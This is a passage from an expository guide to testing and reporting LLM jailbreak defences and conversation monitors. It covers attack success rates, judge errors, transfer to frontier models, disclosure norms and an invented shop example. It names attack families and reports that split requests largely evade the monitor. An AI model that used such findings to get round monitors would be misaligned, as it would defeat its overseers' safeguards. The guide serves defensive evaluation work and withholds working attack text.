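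The judge is a bigger worry, and Niloy and Rahaman call the defence results provisional because of it. It counted every reply as a successful attack unless the reply was very short or contained a stock refusal phrase, and it missed refusals typed with curly apostrophes. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B's ASR was 40.8% with this judge but 18.4% with a language model as judge. Llama's 45% starting point may therefore be too high. If paraphrasing only changed how Llama worded its refusals, the judge would have counted some of that change as protection.

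The comparison is also flawed because each model paraphrased its own prompts. Paraphrasing may have failed on Mistral because Mistral is a worse paraphraser, not because it is harder to protect. Running both paraphrasers with both targets would separate the two explanations. For now, the study is a good reason to test paraphrasing on more models, though its evidence about why the defence failed on Mistral is weak.

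### Do results from small open models carry over?

Attack success rates measured on small open models are a poor guide to those of frontier systems, which have stronger safety training and extra filters. The effect of a defence may still carry over, and whether it does seems to depend on how the defence works.

Guards that read text separately from the target carry over fairly well. Luo and Han chose combinations of defences by attacking Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two old models, then tried them on newer models with a mostly different list of harmful goals:

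| Combination | ASR reduction, old models | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards, a safety reminder and three output guards | 97.4% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| A different pair of input guards | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% |

This is expected because an input guard blocks the same prompt whichever model it protects. The first combination also blocked about 8% of 250 harmless prompts chosen to sound risky, while the models alone rejected none. The attacks were all single messages, and none was adapted to the defences.

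Defences that depend on the target's own behaviour are less predictable. Helm and colleagues tested a defence that puts one example of an attack and a refusal before each prompt. They chose the best example for each of 23 models, then applied it to others from a population of 82. They measured how alike two models were by turning their replies to the same prompts into lists of numbers and calculating the distance between the lists. The further apart two models were, the less an example chosen for one helped the other.

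With a judge that looked for refusal phrases, borrowing from the most similar model reduced the ASR by 32.7 points, compared with 28.6 for another model by the same provider. The same-provider choice was no better than a random model. With a language model as judge, the 4.1-point gap between the most similar and same-provider models shrank to less than a point. Three well-chosen development models gave at least 93% of the benefit of all 23, so a tester may need only a few targets if they behave differently enough.

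Unfortunately, little more than a tendency to refuse may have carried over. The development models complied with 73% of harmless prompts without examples, but only 41% with their own best examples. On new attacks, ASR fell by about as much as refusals of harmless prompts rose, which is no better than refusing at random. Every target in a transfer test therefore needs its own harmless conversations. Helm and colleagues also used only the last message of each multi-turn attack, so we can learn little about conversation monitors from their results.

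Testing on frontier models also poses practical problems. In pilot runs on the most advanced closed models, Luo and Han found ASRs near zero, which left almost nothing for a defence to reduce. They also point out that a provider may apply stricter filters to an account after repeated violations, so a second run can differ from the first. Multi-turn attacks leave more room to measure a defence's effect. Conley and Chang report multi-turn ASRs of 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% for GPT-5.4, although undefended GPT-5.4 had an ASR of only 11% in the *D-Judge* test.

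The *D-Judge* results are the most encouraging evidence for conversations, because the relative reduction on GPT-5.4 was close to that on Llama-3.3-70B. But they cover only one defence and one attack method. A sensible compromise is to establish the effect on frozen open-weight models, including large ones, then check it on a current frontier system and date the result.

### Public, private and refreshed tests

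Freezing the targets doesn't keep the attacks secret from the developers of the next model. Testers can publish a fixed set, keep a set private, replace the set regularly, or publish the program that generates it:

| Kind of test | Can others reproduce it? | Risk of contamination | Comparable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed public set | Yes | High, and rising with age | In form, but later models may have trained on it |
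| Private set | Only through its owner | Low while it stays secret | Yes, until it leaks |
| Refreshed set | Yes, once the owner releases old versions | Low for each new version | Only with a link between versions |
| Published generator | Yes, with the same seed and generator model | Low for exact prompts, higher for their style | Yes, while the generator stays frozen |

When a tester runs a private set on a hosted model, the provider receives every prompt. To limit this exposure, the tester can run the set on local models first and use hosted ones sparingly, under terms that forbid training on the prompts. With a generator, developers can produce thousands of attacks themselves and train on them. A generator that depends on a hosted model will also stop working when the provider withdraws that model.

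A refreshed set is usually the best main test for a defence that will face changing attacks, with a public set beside it so that others can check the method. But if ASR is higher on the July set than on the January set, the system may have become weaker or the attacks may have become harder.

### Linking versions with anchor items

Anchor items are attacks that appear unchanged in successive versions of a test. Suppose each version of the shop's test has 1,000 campaigns, and 200 of them are anchors that the shop keeps secret. The January bot, whose model has since been withdrawn, had an ASR of 20% on the anchors and 20% overall. The July bot gets these results:

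| | Anchors (200) | Other campaigns (800) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| January bot, January test | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| July bot, July test | 10% | 35% | 30% |

The overall ASR has risen by half, but on the same attacks the July bot does twice as well. The new attacks must be harder. To estimate how the January bot would have done on them, the shop can use the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing and which Helm and colleagues used to predict ASRs from a few prompts. It gives each attack $i$ a strength $s_i$ and each target $j$ a resistance $r_j$. The probability of success $p_{ij}$ then follows from

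$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = s_i - r_j.$$

Subtracting one bot's equation from the other's for the same attack removes $s_i$, so the odds of success against the two bots differ by the same factor on every attack. On the anchors, the odds are $0.20/0.80 = 0.25$ for the January bot and $0.10/0.90 \approx 0.11$ for the July bot, a factor of 2.25. On the new attacks, the July bot's odds are $0.35/0.65 \approx 0.54$, so the January bot's would be about $0.54 \times 2.25 \approx 1.21$, which is an ASR of 55%. Over the whole July test, the January bot would have had an ASR of $0.2 \times 20\% + 0.8 \times 55\% = 48\%$, compared with the July bot's 30%.

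The estimate is rough because it treats all the attacks in a group as equally strong and rests on only 40 and 20 successes on the anchors. The 48% could plausibly be anything from 36% to 59%. The Rasch model also assumes that a stronger attack is stronger against every target, which is false for the two attacks whose ranking reversed between Llama 2 and Llama 3. The anchors should therefore include several attack families, and the shop should check whether the improvement is similar in each.

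In a multi-turn test, an anchor must keep the same goal, attacker model, attacker instructions, budget and judge, which is another reason to use an open-weight attacker. Anchors also stop working if the July bot's developers have trained on them, because the bot would then do well on the anchors but no better elsewhere.

The shop can check its estimate against a frozen open-weight target, which didn't change between January and July. Suppose the target's ASR was 40% in January, both on the anchors and overall. If the estimate is right, the Rasch model predicts an ASR of about 69% on the July test. A much lower result would mean that the new attacks are not as hard as estimated from the anchors, perhaps because the anchors have leaked.

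## What to report, with a worked example

A tester can follow every step so far and still mislead readers by leaving out the attacker's budget, the judge's error rates or the test date. Readers then can't tell whether the attack success rate (ASR) applies to their own system, and nobody can repeat the test.

The main official guides don't quite cover this kind of test. The US standards body, NIST, released a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the guidance as voluntary and limited to automated benchmarks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft but leaves out red teaming and safeguard tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers safeguards, but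 it sets out a process for developers rather than a list of figures to publish.

The most detailed checklist, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), comes from image recognition and lists the mistakes that had ruined earlier tests of defences. Luo and Han add five rules for comparing jailbreak defences fairly, but these cover only single-message attacks. Someone testing a conversation monitor has to combine advice from these sources.

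### The claim and the attacker

A report should state its claim first, because the claim determines which figures matter. Chouldechova and colleagues compare an attack success rate (ASR) to a survival rate in a drug trial. They point out that calling a new treatment superior also requires assumptions about other patients, side effects and cost. Testers likewise rely on further assumptions when they conclude that a monitor is more robust because fewer of the tested campaigns succeeded.

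The report should then state the threat model, which describes what attackers want, know and can do. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, either no experiment could contradict the claim or almost any experiment would. For example, no experiment could refute "the monitor makes the bot safer", but a single successful attack would refute "the monitor stops attacks". Stating the threat model also protects the developer. If the kitchenware shop claims robustness within ten messages, an attack that needs 50 is worth knowing about but doesn't refute the claim.

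The AI Security Institute suggests that developers turn their usage policies into requirements and name the attackers they have in mind. Testers can use the draft taxonomy that NIST (2026) released in November as a shared vocabulary for attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

Testers also need to say what the attackers knew about the defence. Carlini and colleagues assume that attackers know how the defence works, a rule that security engineers call Kerckhoffs' principle. They allow a developer to keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. The shop can replace its alarm threshold in a minute, but customers can estimate it by seeing which conversations the monitor ends, so a claim that depends on keeping the threshold secret is weak.

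Many held-out tests use attackers who are unaware of the defence, and Carlini and colleagues also see no justification for studying such attackers. Their objection is right about worst-case claims. But a held-out test measures how well a defence works against attacks whose inventors never studied it. This is useful because many attackers copy methods that worked elsewhere. Stating what the attackers knew about the defence stops readers from mistaking a held-out ASR for a worst case.

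Every ASR should be reported with its budget, as Luo and Han's results show. They sent 100 plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Vicuna, an old open model. With five attempts per request, 58% succeeded at least once. This rose to 83% with 15 attempts, 94% with 36 and 98% with 80.

Their fairness rules give all attackers the same capabilities, because some published attacks assume that the attacker can rewrite the system prompt, which a customer can't do. Attacks of the same kind also get the same query budget, which doesn't change when the testers add a defence. In a multi-turn test, the budget should also cover turns, retries, restarts and any practice on other models.

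### What the testers fixed, and when

A test report should list the attack families, goals, generators and target models that the developers held out, and give the date they froze the defence and its threshold. Without the date, readers can't tell whether someone adjusted the threshold after seeing the results.

A tester can publish evidence of the order of events without publishing the attacks. On the day of the freeze, the tester publishes a hash of the plan and the attack set. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone who later receives the files can check that they match the hash, though a match doesn't prove that the developers never saw the files.

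The tester should also explain how they chose the attacks, because every choice introduces some bias. Luo and Han picked the attacks that worked best on undefended models, but acknowledge that they may have missed attacks suited to a particular defence. Picking attacks that beat one defence would also have been biased, and that defence's developers could fairly have complained of cherry-picking.

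Readers need to know more than a target model's name. Luo and Han give dated names for the OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, but undated ones for Google's, such as gemini-2.5-flash. When a name is undated, readers also need the test dates. They need the settings too. Luo and Han explain that they ran Llama 2 without the safety system prompt that Meta had originally recommended and later removed. A team that kept the prompt would have tested a different system under the same name.

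### Results, errors and costs

Each fold needs its own result, next to the undefended ASR for the same family, because an average can hide one very weak spot. Several attackers may pursue the same goals within a fold. Carlini and colleagues would then count a goal as lost if any of them achieves it. Let $s(a,x)$ be 1 if attacker $a$ achieves goal $x$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\operatorname{mean}_x \max_a s(a,x) \;\ge\; \max_a \operatorname{mean}_x s(a,x).$$

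The left side is the share of goals that at least one attacker achieves, and the right side is the ASR of the best single attacker. If three attackers each achieve 20 of 100 goals with no overlap, the best attacker's ASR is 20%, but together they achieve 60% of the goals. Testers shouldn't combine successes from different folds this way, because each fold tests a separately trained defence.

A report should give the judge's true and false positive rates for each family, with and without the defence. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Luo and Han labelled 500 replies by hand and found that their chosen judge correctly classified 82% of those from undefended models and 90% of those from defended ones. They don't break these figures down by attack, so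 a reader can't tell whether the judge was much less accurate on one of them.

The comparison between 82% and 90% is not quite fair either. Luo and Han chose four of their ten experiments because the automatic labels looked questionable, and the published percentages fit only if all four were run without a defence.

Intervals should reflect the number of separate goals as well as the number of campaigns, and the tester should explain how they calculated the intervals. NIST's report AI 800-3 tested generalised linear mixed models, which can give each test question its own difficulty, on data from 22 AI models and three benchmarks. In many cases, these statistical models measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The benchmarks measured ability, not resistance to attack, but the same kind of statistical model can handle goals that differ in difficulty.

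The tester should report false alarms as carefully as attacks. For a defence that rejects some inputs, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting how performance on ordinary inputs changes with the threshold. A bank and a kitchenware shop could then each choose the threshold that suits them. The tester should also say which harmless conversations they used and whether these came from before or after the freeze.

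Luo and Han's other two rules account for a defence's effect on reply quality and efficiency. They rank defences by how well they preserve the quality of ordinary replies, and advance the best in each group. They chose ranking over a fixed cut-off because their quality score only compares one model's replies with another's, so it has no natural pass mark. They also weigh safety, reply quality and efficiency together. The combination that cut ASR by 97.4% used guard models with 43 billion parameters in total and added about two seconds to the average reply. The pair of guards that cut it by 86.7% had 7 billion and added no delay. Many companies would reasonably choose the smaller pair, but they can only do so if the testers publish model sizes and delays as well as ASR.

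Comparisons with an earlier defence should use the worst result anyone has found for it. If a developer claimed 99% accuracy under attack and a later attack reduced it to 80%, Carlini and colleagues recommend that new papers cite 80%. By that rule, a developer comparing a new defence with Meta SecAlign under adaptive attack should cite the 96% attack success rate (ASR) that tuned attacks achieved, not the original 2%.

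### Failed attacks and changes of plan

Testers tend to publish the attacks that worked. They should also report attempts that failed because the attacker refused, lost track of its goal or ran out of budget, separately from attacks that the defence stopped.

Carlini and colleagues suggest simple checks on the attacks. A larger budget should never lower the ASR, except by chance, and a newly invented attack should work on a defence already known to be broken. They prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a huge table of near-copies. The remaining attacks can go in an appendix.

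Most tests depart from their plan somewhere, for example because a target model becomes unavailable or the judge turns out to misclassify one family. The International Network advises evaluators who refine their method as they go to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The same log would suit a robustness test if it also recorded whether the tester had already seen the held-out results when making each change. Dropping 20 goals before the first campaign is routine, but a developer who drops them after seeing the results could choose the ones that move the ASR in the direction they want.

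Readers should use these items to find where a particular test might have gone wrong, not to score it. Carlini and colleagues warn that following their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. Some of the strongest defences of the time didn't meet every item, and a useless defence could meet them all.

### What developers publish

AI companies usually publish safety results for a new model in a document called a system card or model card. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether a model's safeguards work or to compare safeguards between models. The think tank recommends that companies report false positive rates on harmless prompts, how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, and what the model does after they are bypassed.

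GovAI also wants separate results for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. If the kitchenware shop connects its bot directly to a model, it may not get the filters that the developer tested in its own chat app.

Three documents from developers show what reports tend to leave out. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gives the number of prompts that drew a bad reply, but not the number of bad replies. The company's 2026 paper on its newer classifiers comes much closer to the list above. It defines a serious vulnerability, counts the attackers' queries and gives the share of ordinary traffic that the filters refuse. Sangfor's paper on its guardrail relies mainly on F1. Readers would learn more from separate rates for missed attacks and false alarms, and from the date of the first successful attack.

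In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, explain that a C+ means risk assessment with uneven validity and little external input. The grades cover risk assessment in general, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the companies test their safeguards.

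### What to withhold

Testers can normally publish the claim, the names of the attack families, the budgets, the success rates and the false alarms. They should hold back working attack messages, harmful replies and any attacker model they trained to beat the defence, because these would help attackers more than readers. Luo and Han similarly published their code but not the harmful text, and they informed the companies whose models they had attacked.

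Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing the complete code and the trained model, so that others can test a defence without rebuilding it. One team that re-tested published image defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. That argument is convincing for a research prototype, but a public copy of a monitor in daily use would let attackers practise in private, with no risk of a ban. The developer can give reviewers access to the live version and release an older or smaller one to everybody else.

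Customers who rely on a monitor need to know its weak points, so the worst fold is worth publishing even though it also shows attackers which attack family to use. That family's name is often public already. A short delay while the developer repairs the monitor is reasonable, but an indefinite one mostly protects the developer's reputation.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose disclosure terms for outside researchers who find jailbreaks. Confidentiality agreements would cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work broadly once the company had fixed the flaw or an agreed period had passed. Until then, they could warn governments and other affected developers.

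Current terms are often stricter. Anthropic's bounty programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks without consent, even once they are resolved. OpenAI's non-disclosure terms cover all prompts and findings. Anthropic's newer channel for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 requires no non-disclosure agreement, and researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he is not neutral, but the article quotes the restrictions from the companies' terms.

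According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute said bug bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could help reduce the risk.

### How outside reviewers can check the rest

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), argues that evaluators should share enough about their methods for others to interpret the results accurately. Someone independent has to read any evidence that is kept secret. The AI Security Institute recommends that third parties either gather the evidence or assess what the developer gathered, and that developers publish their reasoning, with redactions if necessary.

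A reviewer could check the shop's test in an afternoon or two by comparing the attack files with the published hash, reading a random sample of campaigns without seeing the judge's verdicts, and then rerunning some campaigns on the saved models. They should also add a few goals of their own, because a developer may have chosen goals that the monitor handles well.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the same point about companies that build the most advanced models. They want auditors to choose their own measures, not just confirm the company's. A company could protect secrets by showing certain material to only a few auditors on its premises. The full findings would go to the board and sometimes to regulators, and the public would get a summary.

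Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, the top two of which they say are not yet feasible. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level. An outside review today is therefore good at catching mistakes but much worse at catching a developer who hides evidence. The findings can also go out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each one and treat it as expired when those assumptions no longer hold.

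Companies have reasons not to examine reported flaws too closely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that developers grade the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, often with unpublished criteria, and that admitting to a serious one hurts their reputation. They suggest that developers publish the criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. They eventually want a neutral organisation to receive reports, grade them and alert every affected company. Computer security has had such a body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988, and in July 2026 a group of university researchers released a tool that sends it reports of AI flaws. Developers don't have to respond to these reports, so the tool's usefulness depends on whether they do.

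### An invented example

The kitchenware shop wants to know how well its conversation monitor works against unfamiliar attacks. It sorts known attacks into six families and holds out each one in turn. An attacker model attempts 100 forbidden goals, such as getting an unauthorised discount or a staff code, against each of three models that the shop might use for its bot. That makes 300 campaigns per family with the monitor and another 300 without it. All the details and figures are invented.

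| Item | What the shop reports |
|---|---|
| Claim | Monitors built this way reduce the ASR of attack families missing from their training |
| Attacker's knowledge | Sees the bot's replies, knows nothing about the monitor |
| Budget | One conversation of up to 12 messages, two retries per message, no restarts |
| Held out | One family per fold, all 100 goals, and 2,000 harmless conversations from November |
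| Dates | The shop froze its plan and thresholds on 2 November 2026 and ran the campaigns from 9 to 20 November |
| Targets | Three open-weight models, with saved weights and settings |
| Judge | A language model, with error rates for each family from hand-labelled campaigns |
| Cost | Six training runs, 3,600 campaigns, and 0.2 seconds of delay per message |
| Failed attacks | The attacker model refused to continue in 24 campaigns, which count as failures |
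| Changes of plan | The shop dropped 20 of 120 goals before testing, because staff are allowed to grant those requests |
| Withheld | Transcripts of successful attacks, which outside reviewers can read |

The shop then gives the ASR for each fold:

| Family held out | No monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | 60% | 4% |
| False claims of authority | 60% | 5% |
| Role-play | 60% | 9% |
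| Disguised text | 60% | 12% |
| Instructions hidden in pasted text | 60% | 15% |
| Requests split into harmless-looking pieces | 60% | 45% |

The mean ASR with the monitor is 15%, but it describes the results poorly because split requests succeed 45% of the time, while the other five families average 9%. Split requests are a weakness on all three targets, with ASRs of 38%, 44% and 53%.

The judge makes more mistakes on split requests, because it sometimes counts an attack as successful when the pieces don't add up to anything useful. On these requests, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 15%, with or without the monitor. Correcting for these errors leaves the undefended rate at $(0.60-0.15)/0.75=60\%$ and lowers the defended rate to $(0.45-0.15)/0.75=40\%$.

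The shop can't apply the same error rates to the other families. If the judge wrongly counted 15% of failed attacks as successes, even a perfect monitor would have a measured ASR of about 15%, so a figure of 4% would be implausible. On the other five families, the hand labels show that the judge has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Correcting for those errors changes each defended ASR by less than one percentage point.

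The campaigns are not independent, because each goal appears against three targets. With a design effect of 2, the 300 campaigns give about as much information as 150 independent ones, and the uncorrected 45% has a 95% interval of about 37% to 53%. After correction, the monitor lowers the ASR for split requests by 20 points, but the interval runs from about 5 to 35 points, even if the judge's error rates are exactly right. This interval treats the campaigns with and without the monitor as independent, and pairing them by goal would probably narrow it. The monitor very likely helps against split requests, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

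The shop had set the thresholds so that the monitors would stop 1% of October's harmless conversations. In November, when a sale brought in more customers asking about discounts, the monitors stopped 3% of harmless conversations. They still did far better than random refusal, since ending 3% of conversations at random would lower an ASR of 60% only to about 58%.

These figures support the following claim:

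> In November 2026, on three named models, monitors built by this method reduced the success rate of five unfamiliar attack families from about 60% to 15% or less. The success rate of a sixth family, split requests, fell only to about 40%. The attackers had one conversation of up to 12 messages and did not know about the monitor. The monitors also stopped about 3% of new harmless conversations.

On average, the monitor stopped about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The results do not support the claim that "the monitor stops 85% of unseen attacks". The 85% comes from subtracting the mean ASR from 100%, which counts the 40% of campaigns that failed without the monitor as attacks it stopped.

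Even "three quarters of unseen attacks" would be an overstatement, because the six families are not a fair sample of the attacks customers will try next. If they were a random sample, the mean of 15% would still have an interval from zero to about 31%. If customers learn that split requests work, the overall ASR will move towards 40%.
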